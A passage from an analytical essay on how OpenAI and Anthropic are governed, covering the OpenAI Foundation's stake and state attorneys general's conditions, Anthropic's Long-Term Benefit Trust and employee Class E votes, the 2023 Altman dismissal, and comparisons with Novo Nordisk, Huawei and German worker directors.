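When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI says this ties the charity's resources to the company's growth. The warrant also gives the charity a reason to prefer speed over caution, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could influence the safety committee.

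OpenAI gives percentages only for the closing date, but later ones can be estimated. In March 2026 investors committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Sky News Arabia's *OpenAI تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*. If the valuation includes the new money, the new shares make up about 14% of the company, and holders who bought none kept about 86% of their former percentage. The Foundation would then hold about 22% and Microsoft about 23%. A 22% stake would be worth $190 billion, which agrees with Not For Private Gain's figure of close to $200 billion. Shares for employees would lower both percentages further, and any purchases by Microsoft would raise its own.

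Dilution makes it easier for other shareholders to remove directors, though it doesn't affect the Foundation's right to appoint them. With a 22% stake, the Foundation would lose a removal vote if holders of about 86% of the other shares voted against it. With a 15% stake, it would lose if holders of about 78% did.

A stock market listing would add many more shareholders to that vote. OpenAI confidentially filed for one in June 2026 but has postponed the listing. That month The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* relayed a New York Times report that Altman had called any valuation below $1 trillion a "nonstarter" and that advisers were worried about volatile markets. In September he gave a different reason. Business Today's *2026 public debut* quotes him ruling out 2026 because of the work required "for safety and alignment". He may well have meant it, since the Hugging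 Face attack came between the two statements, but the company was already leaning towards a delay when price was the main concern.

By December OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was also struggling to raise money privately. It wanted up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in September. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) put its latest quarterly operating loss at about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay.

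Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's special rights and the safety committee's contract would remain in force after a stock market listing. A listing would not automatically end them, but new investors may press for changes before they buy. The Foundation's board, which is nearly identical to the company's, would decide whether to agree.

### What the attorneys general obtained

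Charities have no owners to sue directors who neglect the mission, so the law gives this job to state officials. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets or do business there, even if they incorporated elsewhere. If either had sued, OpenAI could have faced a long court case over whether the plan violated its charitable purpose.

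Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to examine the terms. She and California's Rob Bonta agreed not to object a year later, after OpenAI had made about 20 commitments. These include the Foundation's control of the board, the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the safety committee's powers. OpenAI also agreed to the following:

- A majority of the company's directors must be independent of management, although the company's own board judges who qualifies.
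- The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and technology that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law asks of a PBC.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties.
- The company must publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, and use it to carry out the mission. The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. That promise isn't in the certificate of incorporation, so it probably doesn't bind the company legally.
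- OpenAI must continue its work to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

The states also gained continuing powers. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker rights for OpenAI's Class N stock. Bonta's office can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The office also meets senior company staff every quarter and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the agreement. Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes. Neither state has an automatic veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to sue, which Jennings has said her office is willing to do.

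In this case, the state used its leverage to push OpenAI back towards its mission, and achieved more than the Foundation's directors had proposed by themselves. But a state can use the same leverage for other aims. California's agreement opens with praise for the thousands of jobs OpenAI has created, and its first term keeps both headquarters in the state, with an exception for the mission and the boards' legal duties. Any move out of California requires 21 days' notice. The headquarters requirement has little to do with whether AGI benefits humanity. A future attorney general might use a review to demand something more harmful, and the company could find it hard to refuse if it needed a quick decision.

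Anthropic is not exposed in this way because no charity controls it. The federal government could also put pressure on OpenAI through the OpenAI Foundation's tax exemption. Charitable control therefore binds a developer to a public purpose more than founder shares do, but it also leaves the developer more exposed to pressure from the officials who interpret that purpose.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who now runs a rival developer, challenged the conversion in a lawsuit filed in federal court in California in 2024. He argued that Altman and others had turned a charity into a vehicle for private gain. The case went to trial in spring 2026.

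Musk's suit had not undone the recapitalization by September 2026, four months after Kolter's testimony. The Foundation still held OpenAI's Class N stock, the company had not amended its charter since the restructuring, and it was still preparing to list its shares in December. So far, the attorneys general have changed the structure far more through negotiation than Musk has through his lawsuit. The trial informed the public mainly through sworn evidence from Kolter and Taylor about how the Foundation behaves.

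Musk may also have strengthened the case for keeping the nonprofit in charge when he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for its assets in February 2025. OpenAI's board refused the offer. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile bid. Such rights protect incumbent directors from a buyer they dislike, as well as protecting the charitable mission.

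### Lessons from industrial foundations

Foundations have controlled large companies in northern Europe for generations. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk through a holding company and has about 77% of the votes. Most of its stake is in A shares, which carry ten times as many votes as the publicly traded B shares. The foundation's own rules forbid it to sell the A shares. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it can block any attempt by outsiders to remove a director.

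The Novo Nordisk Foundation also uses its votes. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors announced they would leave after disagreeing with the foundation over how much of the board to replace. The foundation's chair, a former chief executive of the company, also became chair of the company's board. The dispute was about the company's weak response to competition in weight-loss drugs, so a charitable owner is not necessarily less commercial than others.

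In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), the economist Steen Thomsen and three colleagues found that foundations kept their companies longer than other owners did. Foundation-owned companies also replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. This supports the claim that foundations are patient, but founders usually give a foundation a business that is already established and profitable, and such a business would be more likely to survive under any owner. Survival also doesn't measure the harm a company does to outsiders.

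Separating votes from money also works quite well for AI developers, because a foundation can keep formal control through many funding rounds. If Novo Nordisk doubled its share count by selling B shares to outsiders, its foundation would still have about 59% of the votes. OpenAI's arrangement is stronger, since the Foundation keeps its full right to appoint directors no matter how many new ordinary shares OpenAI issues.

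The patience associated with foundation ownership is much harder to transfer to OpenAI. Novo Nordisk pays for its research out of profits and sends dividends to its foundation, so it rarely needs to ask investors for anything. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026 and was seeking more before the year ended, so an investor could threaten to cut off funds, as in Weiss's example.

The OpenAI Foundation also could not easily replace an investor who withdrew. Its assets are mostly OpenAI stock, which would probably lose value when the company needed help. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, less than a tenth of the company's operating loss in a single quarter.

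## Control by an independent trust at Anthropic

Anthropic also lets an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), choose most of its directors. The trust's single Class T share has no economic rights, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's stake gains value when OpenAI's share price rises. The trustees gain nothing if Anthropic rushes out a profitable model, but they also have no money to offer the company if investors pull out.

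### A trust without beneficiaries

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a goal. In an ordinary trust, the trustees manage property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), explain that the LTBT's trustees must make sure Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. All three were Anthropic's outside lawyers and helped design the trust, so their account is more reliable on how the trust works than on whether it is a good arrangement.

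The trust's goal is the same balance that the directors of a public benefit corporation must strike. A trustee who pursued safety with no regard for shareholders' returns would arguably be breaking the trust's rules.

Anthropic can go to court to enforce the trust's rules, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. The public can't, and no state attorney general supervises the trust as a charity, so nobody represents the public if the trustees do nothing.

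### Who the trustees are

Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The company's board picked the first five in 2023 after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have elected their own successors. Each term lasts one year, so a trustee needs the others' support to stay on.

Quartz (2026) reports that the trustees own no part of Anthropic and are paid only for their time and service. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees make the final choice about appointments, but must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The selection of trustees is therefore somewhat less independent of management and investors than Quartz reports.

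Four trustees were serving in July 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, works in global health and was running the Clinton Health Access Initiative when he joined.
- Richard Fontaine is a national security specialist who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. According to Anthropic, he has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board.
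- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose fields are law and international affairs, joined in January 2026.
- Ben Bernanke, an economist, chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and joined in July 2026.

Only Shah remained from the original five trustees, and none of the four was a specialist in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center and the best-known safety researcher among the first trustees, left in April 2024. Trustees without that background may find it hard to tell which models are dangerous, which is the competence problem Weiss describes. They can ask Anthropic for expert help, but the company would then be helping them check its own judgement.

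### From one board seat to four

The trust gained its power over the board in steps, on a timetable set out in Anthropic's charter. AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI companies' safety practices, obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and reported the timetable in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024).

| Date | Seats that the trust could fill | Size of the board |
|---|---|---|
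| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| July 2024 | 2 | 5 |
| November 2024 | 3 | 5 |
| Listing, November 2026 | 4 | 7 |

The trust was due to get its third seat on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money so quickly that the seat became due two and a half years earlier, so in this respect taking investors' money strengthened the trust. Anthropic said it gave the trust seats gradually because a young company works best with few people to satisfy, but needs more checks as it matures and has larger effects on society.

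In 2023 Anthropic also created a board seat for a director elected by investors from its Series C funding round onward. Those investors lost that advantage with the listing, because the founders' Class F share now outweighs all other votes for the directors the trust does not choose.

The trust's fourth seat may be less secure than the other three. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust Amid Profitability*, the trust directly elects three directors and nominates a fourth, whom it can appoint or remove only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The article is a partly machine-written version of a CTV News story and needs caution, but it is compatible with the prospectus, in which Anthropic tells investors that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove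 a majority of the board.

If the article is right, the trust can be sure of only three of the seven votes. To dismiss Dario Amodei against the founders' wishes, it would need a fourth vote from a director whom the founders' committee had approved and whom the trust could not replace alone. Amodei's sister Daniela sits on that committee under Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies, and KSL says Anthropic counts as a controlled company because of the trust's power over the board. That formal power would therefore have given the founders a way to limit the trust.

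### What the trustees can do about a decision

Suppose that Anthropic's executives want to release a model and the trustees think it needs another six months of safety tests. The trustees have no power to stop the release themselves, but they can take several steps:

1. They can ask for the test results. Their agreement with Anthropic lets them request any information or resources that they reasonably need. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information.
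2. They can advise the board and the executives to wait. Nobody has to follow the advice.
3. They can remove directors whom they elected and who favour the release, and elect others who are more cautious.
4. If the cautious directors then have a majority, they can order a delay or dismiss the chief executive.

The model might well be on sale before the third step. Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The directors they elect must use their own judgement and owe their duties to the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that it didn't expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions, only in long-range matters such as whether the company's leaders had an incentive to protect models from theft by other countries.

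The trust therefore influences a release mainly by choosing directors beforehand, and because those directors know it can replace them. The rule against a financial stake applies to the trustees, but the directors they choose may have a reason to care about the share price, since companies often pay directors partly in stock, as Anthropic noted when it announced the trust.

The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions that could greatly change the company. According to AI Lab Watch, the 2024 charter gave the trust five calendar days to intervene before Anthropic sold or transferred stock with at least half of the total votes. AI Lab Watch would have preferred a threshold of 2%, since smaller transactions could also shift a good deal of power. Five days might be enough to replace a few directors if the trustees had candidates ready, but it isn't long to study a complicated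 deal.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, the general counsel, told them it couldn't. That was a fair answer for the immediate future, because the trust could then elect only one of the five directors. It is much less convincing now that the trust elects a majority. If the board dismissed Amodei, Anthropic's staff could also respond as OpenAI's staff did to Altman's dismissal.

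### Who can change or end the trust

Morley and colleagues described three ways to make major changes to the trust as it stood in 2023:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

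The lawyers called the last route a "failsafe" to protect shareholders from the trustees. Neither they nor Anthropic said how large the supermajority had to be, only that it would grow over time.

The charter contained some of the missing numbers. Longterm Wiki is an online reference work that used a language model to compare its entries with their sources. Its *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) gives one threshold for overriding the trust as 75% of the voting power until November 2025, excluding Class T stock and non-voting preferred stock. An alternative route depended on majorities among the founders' shares and the preferred stock, so the 75% figure alone makes the trust look harder to override than it was.

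AI Lab Watch found that any change to the trust's rights in the charter needed the approval of at least 75% of the directors, or four on a board of five, as well as the shareholders' votes. Once the trust had elected three directors, the shareholders would have needed the support of at least two whom the trust had chosen and could remove. AI Lab Watch also noticed a clause that seemed to forbid Anthropic from weakening the trust at all while the Class T stock existed, but suspected it had misunderstood the clause.

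Investors can no longer rely on these rules from the 2024 charter, because Anthropic had to revise it to create the Class F and Class E shares. The prospectus's description of capital stock should give the current thresholds. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is now the only way to overrule it without the trustees' consent, outside investors have lost the failsafe that the lawyers designed for them, and Amazon, Google and public shareholders could not remove the trust even if they all wanted to.

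The trust would then be safer from investors but more exposed to the people it exists to check. Anthropic's founders would need help from staff, many of whom work for them and would gain from a higher share price. If the old requirement for approval by 75% of the directors also survived, six of the seven would have to agree, including at least three of the four Class T directors. The trust can replace most of those directors before they vote, so whether the requirement survived matters a great deal.

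### How well the "powerless trust" argument has held up

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) argued that the public evidence was consistent with the trust losing its powers if it ever displeased shareholders. Even if shareholders never used the failsafe, the threat of it might stop the trustees from acting. AI Lab Watch suspected that Anthropic was keeping the thresholds secret because they would make the company look bad.

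The charter was better than that suspicion implied. AI Lab Watch found nothing alarming in it, which it counted as a small point in Anthropic's favour. It expected the rule on directors' approval to protect the trust well once the trust could elect a majority of directors. It still had doubts about the separate Trust Agreement, which Anthropic had not published. One worry was that shareholders could use their right to enforce the trust to control it. An independent person told AI Lab Watch that such rights are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules, but the site had not verified this.

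There is now less reason for the article's concern that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough stock to reach the supermajority easily. According to Israel, neither company had voting shares in 2024, and shares without votes did not count towards the threshold. The Class N shares they own now normally have no votes either.

The evidence for slow appointments is much stronger. Jason Matheny, one of the first trustees, left in December 2023, and Christiano left four months later. When AI Lab Watch published its reading of the charter, the trust had replaced neither and had left a board seat empty. The trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024 but was still making appointments in April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis. In July 2026, four months before the listing, it had four trustees rather than the five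 Anthropic intended. A trust that takes a year to find a director would struggle to replace several during a crisis, even though vacancies don't take away its legal powers.

A commenter on the article distinguished between governance that is ineffective by design and governance that is ineffective in practice. The argument that Anthropic's governance is ineffective by design is weaker now than it was in 2024, at least where investors are concerned. There is much less evidence about how it works in practice. The trust has appointed directors, including Narasimhan and Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who became Anthropic's lead independent director. Narasimhan also sits on the board's safety and risk committee, so at least one of the trust's appointees reviews the subject most important to the trust.

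No disagreement between the trustees and Anthropic's management seems to have become public. The two sides may agree, or the trustees may win arguments in private or may never have asked for anything that management strongly opposed. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told CTV News that the real test would come when serving the public became costly, according to Head Topics. Formal powers can be hard to use against a determined management, as the independent board of Ben & Jerry's found in its disputes with the ice cream company's owner.

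There is also a case for letting someone override the trust. AI Lab Watch accepted that another group might need to step in if the trustees did something illegitimate, and did not argue for giving the trust as much power as possible. Five trustees who choose their own successors could drift away from the mission or come under the influence of a government or a rival. But it is hard to find a group that would act only in such cases, because shareholders would also have an interest in acting whenever the trust cost them money, and founders whenever it threatened their jobs.

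### After the founders' share ends

The staggered board takes effect once Anthropic has taken back the founders' Class F share. A board of seven would have two groups of two directors and one group of three, with one group up for election each year.

With the trust still in place, a hostile investor could win only the three seats that the trust does not fill. If one of those seats came up for election each year, winning all three would take three annual meetings. Delaware law normally lets shareholders remove directors from a staggered board before their terms end only for cause, such as serious misconduct.

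If the Class T share were also gone, shareholders could eventually take over the whole board. They would need four seats, which would take two annual meetings because no group of directors has more than three. The delay would give directors, whether careful or reckless, time to look for a friendlier buyer or persuade shareholders to change their minds.

KSL reports that Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T stock passes to someone not bound by its mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but these are loose enough that the new owner could elect directors who gave safety very little weight.

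## Votes held only by employees

Anthropic's founders can't overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust on their own. If Mowshowitz has read the company's filing correctly, they also need votes from employees, who cast them through a class of stock that investors can't buy.

Employees have power over every AI developer even without votes, because nobody else can build and run its models, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. Giving employees votes makes a developer more independent only if they want different things from its investors, and most employees also own stock.

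### How Anthropic's Class E works

Anthropic says only, on the cover of its filing, that Class E, the stock for employees other than the co-founders, carries votes on "certain limited matters". Popular AI describes these as "specified protections". This suggests that these employees vote on whether to remove certain safeguards, but not on ordinary business such as electing directors.

According to Mowshowitz, each employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Someone who pledged 10,000 shares would then have about ten times the votes of someone who pledged 1,000. The rule favours people who have given up part of their gain from a rising share price. But most of them still own the shares they didn't pledge, and donors also have a reason to want the pledged shares to rise in value.

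Anthropic's earlier charter gave employees no power to overrule the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found no provision for doing so in the version that applied shortly before the listing. Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. Loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Anthropic planned a new charter for the listing, so Mowshowitz could still be right about the present rules. The unpublished agreement may also contain a way to overrule the trust.

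Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's employees break ties. In September 2026, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that employee stock would serve as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. But under the structure Anthropic filed a month later, the Class F share generally follows the other shareholders' votes when the founders are deadlocked. In The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer remarks that he would not have thought of giving the tie-breaker to the public.

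Employees therefore don't seem to settle disputes among the founders. Anthropic may have dropped the idea before it filed, or The Information's sources may have meant a dispute between the founders and the trust, which would fit Mowshowitz's account of what the employees' votes are for.

Mowshowitz reports that Class E ends when Class F does. If too few founders remained and Anthropic took back their share, employees would lose their special votes too. They could not then use those votes to take the founders' place or to defend the trust against hostile shareholders after the founders had gone.

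How the class would work in a real dispute depends partly on how large a majority it needs, whether ballots are secret, and whether employees keep their votes after leaving the company. These terms should be in the prospectus.

### Four founders against 5,300 employees

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Suppose that four of the seven founders want to overrule the trust because its directors are holding back a profitable model, and that most employees agree with the trust. Assume also that the founders need a simple majority among themselves and another among the Class E votes. (The Founder LLC requires more than a simple majority for some decisions, and this may be one of them.)

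If each employee has one vote, the four founders need the support of 2,651 people. They lose if most of the staff oppose them.

The result can be very different if votes follow pledged shares. Say that 500 early employees have pledged an average of 60,000 shares each, and that the other 4,800 have pledged an average of 1,500. The early employees then have 30 million votes and everyone else has 7.2 million. If 400 early employees support the founders, and the other 100 join all 4,800 later employees in opposing them, the votes come out as follows:

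| How the votes count | For the founders | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per person | 400 (8%) | 4,900 (92%) | The trust prevails |
| One per pledged share | 24 million (65%) | 13.2 million (35%) | The founders prevail |
| Square root of each person's pledged shares | 98,000 (32%) | 210,000 (68%) | The trust prevails |

If votes were weighted by pledged shares, 311 early employees, about 6% of the staff, would have enough votes for a majority. If each person's votes instead equaled the square root of their pledged shares, larger pledges would still carry more votes, but the early employees could no longer outvote everyone else.

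The share numbers in this example are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a skewed distribution. Anthropic had a little over 800 employees in spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, so most of today's staff joined later, when the stock was much more expensive. A $1 million stock grant was about 16 times as large a share of the company at the March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion as at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion.

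Early staff also had more reason to pledge equity. Anthropic once advertised to job applicants a three-to-one match on donated equity, for up to half of an employee's grant. It later advertised a one-to-one match, for up to a quarter.

Class E would not help the staff in a general shareholder vote, which any four founders can win by themselves.

### How OpenAI's staff won without votes

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner; and Tasha McCauley. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as the board's chair, and he resigned from the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology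 officer, became interim chief executive.

The directors acted within their legal powers. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. The directors gave few reasons, even to the staff. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees the next day that the dismissal was not a response to wrongdoing or to problems with safety or finances. Sutskever later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

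Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The directors also explored a merger with Anthropic, which Dario Amodei rejected, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). On Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced within hours that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company. Microsoft later offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined them.

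On Monday, employees wrote to the directors, calling them "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". The signatories threatened to join Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Around 500 people had signed when the letter became public, and by the last reported counts more than 700 of about 770 employees had. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

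The employees also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year. Without Altman, Thrive might have withdrawn. If most of the staff had followed him to Microsoft, OpenAI's shares might have become almost worthless.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers. The share sale later went ahead. In March 2024 a law firm's review found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

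It is hard to separate loyalty from financial interest here, because both gave employees reason to want Altman back. Fear may also have played a part. Toner said in 2024 that employees had come to believe OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that some were afraid to oppose him. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that some employees had felt pressured to sign the letter and that few really wanted to work for Microsoft. The letter may therefore have overstated how many people would have left, but the directors could hardly risk assuming that it did.

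The staff's threat was also much stronger because Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors, backed it. Unless a company like Microsoft hires them all, seven hundred people can't easily find new jobs together in a week with enough computing capacity to continue their work. To stop a launch that Microsoft favoured, employees would have had to find another employer or be ready to leave without one.

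A smaller group of dissenters has much less power. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control very capable AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had lost out to "shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, where he leads alignment research. His move strengthened a competitor, but OpenAI kept operating after he left.

OpenAI's staff gained no lasting formal control from their victory. They had no right to choose the new directors or to vote on the next dispute. Anthropic's Class E would improve on this because employees could support or oppose the founders in a vote without threatening to destroy the company. But if Anthropic's trust dismissed Amodei and the staff reacted as OpenAI's did, Class E would give them a legal way to help the founders defeat the trust.

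### The case for employee votes

Employees know things that trustees and outside directors may never hear. They run the safety tests, see which results worry their colleagues, and know whether executives have cut a review short. A trustee who relies on management's summary of a test knows less about it than the employee who ran it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter arguing that, without effective government oversight, employees, current and former, were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account.

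Inside knowledge is unevenly spread among employees. Most of Anthropic's 5,300 employees don't run safety tests, and a salesperson may know little more about a new model's risks than a careful reader of the company's publications. An employee vote would make good use of inside knowledge only if those who have it could share it with the other voters. Companies often restrict such information even internally, sometimes for good reasons, such as to prevent leaks about how to misuse a model.

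Employees are also expensive to lose. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 came to more than $6.6 million per employee, and rivals would gladly hire many of its researchers. Under California law, employers generally cannot stop staff from joining a competitor. Shareholders can usually replace a director in a day, but before overriding employees they would have to consider whether they could replace them.

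Having many voters also makes it harder for outsiders to influence the vote. An outsider who wanted the support of the Founder LLC would need to persuade or threaten only four people. With one vote per employee, the outsider would need to persuade or threaten thousands, and a secret ballot would make it hard to know whether the threats had worked. Weighting votes by pledged shares removes much of this benefit, since in the example above the outsider could concentrate on 311 early employees. They would be easy to find if the company or their colleagues knew who had pledged the most.

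### How employers, investors and governments can influence the voters

The strongest objection is that employees are investors themselves. The Decoder reported that in 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of people who had been there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each. Anyone who reached that limit had at least $10 million of stock and kept at least $8 million. Anthropic's valuation was about 24 times higher at its listing, so the remaining stock would probably be worth well over $100 million, even after allowing for new shares. If delaying a model cut the share price by 5%, this employee would lose more than $5 million on paper, while the trustees would lose nothing.

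Wealth may also make employees harder to pressure. An employee who has already sold several million dollars of stock can afford to resign or to vote against the chief executive. Someone who joined last year and would lose mostly unvested stock by leaving is in a weaker position to do either. Since Anthropic listed, more of its staff can sell their shares, so the company's financial hold over them should weaken with time.

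If only employees hold votes, managers can change the electorate by hiring and dismissing staff. Anthropic's management hired more than four fifths of the present workforce in about a year and a half. Hiring can shift the electorate's views even if managers don't screen for loyalty, because people who strongly disagree with a company's direction are less likely to apply. If votes end when employment does, managers could also dismiss opponents before a ballot, and most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason.

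Employees with votes might hesitate to oppose management, even in private, if the company could take away much of their wealth. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity and released former employees from the agreements.

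A government can put pressure on individual employees without changing the company's charter. An H-1B visa ties a foreign worker's right to stay in the United States to a job, and an engineer who loses that job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. This affects many of the people AI developers most need. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 37% of the leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in the United States.

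Employees on classified projects also need security clearances, which the executive branch can withdraw with little court review. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to suspend clearances held at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne because it employed Chris Krebs, who as a federal official had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Krebs resigned from SentinelOne a week after the order, saying he wanted to fight it without involving the company.

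Employees who need a visa or a clearance might vote for whatever a government wanted, or abstain. A secret ballot would protect them from punishment for their individual votes, but not from a threat to punish everyone if the vote went against the government. Staff have signed open letters against military uses of AI despite these risks, so such pressure doesn't always work.

### Who owns Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, has no outside shareholders and describes itself as wholly owned by its employees. In *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019), the economist Christopher Balding and the legal scholar Donald Clarke argued that the employees don't own the company in any normal sense.

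Balding and Clarke traced Huawei's ownership through company records. A holding company owned all of the operating company. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, owned about 1% of the holding company, and a trade union committee owned the other 99%. Employees owned "virtual shares", which were contracts with the company that paid them a share of the profits. Employees couldn't sell these shares to anyone else and normally had to give them up when they left. Balding and Clarke considered this a profit-sharing scheme that had nothing to do with control.

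Balding and Clarke then examined who controls Chinese trade unions. A union's members have no claim to its assets, and its officials answer to higher-level unions under a national federation led by the Communist Party. Balding and Clarke concluded that Huawei could be considered effectively state-owned if its union committee worked like a normal Chinese union, but they had no direct evidence that union officials or the party directed Huawei through the committee.

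Huawei replied at a press conference, where Jiang Xisheng, the board's chief secretary, said that the union committee was only a legal vehicle and that the union had no part in running the business. Chinese law limits this type of company to 50 registered shareholders, but almost 97,000 employees held virtual shares at the end of 2018. Those employees elected 115 representatives, who elected the board. Huawei also acknowledged that Ren could veto some major decisions.

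Both sides broadly agree on the documents but disagree about whether the elections give employees real control or are an internal custom that lasts only as long as the registered owner and Ren allow it. Employees may in practice elect representatives who challenge management. But if the union committee refused to accept the result, employees would have to rely on their contracts and Huawei's internal rules, because the company's register names the committee as the shareholder.

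Huawei's virtual shares pay employees but don't make them legal shareholders, while Anthropic's Class E gives employees a vote as shareholders but pays them nothing. Anthropic's version is better for employee independence, provided that its charter protects the vote and employees can use it without losing their jobs.

Having no outside investors also gives Huawei little protection from the Chinese state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, whoever owns the organization. The employees' votes would therefore not exempt Huawei, even if Balding and Clarke were wrong about the union. Huawei says it has never received a request to spy and would refuse one.

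### Worker directors in Germany

Employees can also have seats on the board. Large German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. Most companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees must give workers' representatives a third of the seats on this board, and larger ones must give them half. At the larger companies, the shareholders' side can still normally outvote the workers' side, because it can choose the chair, who has a second vote if the board is tied.

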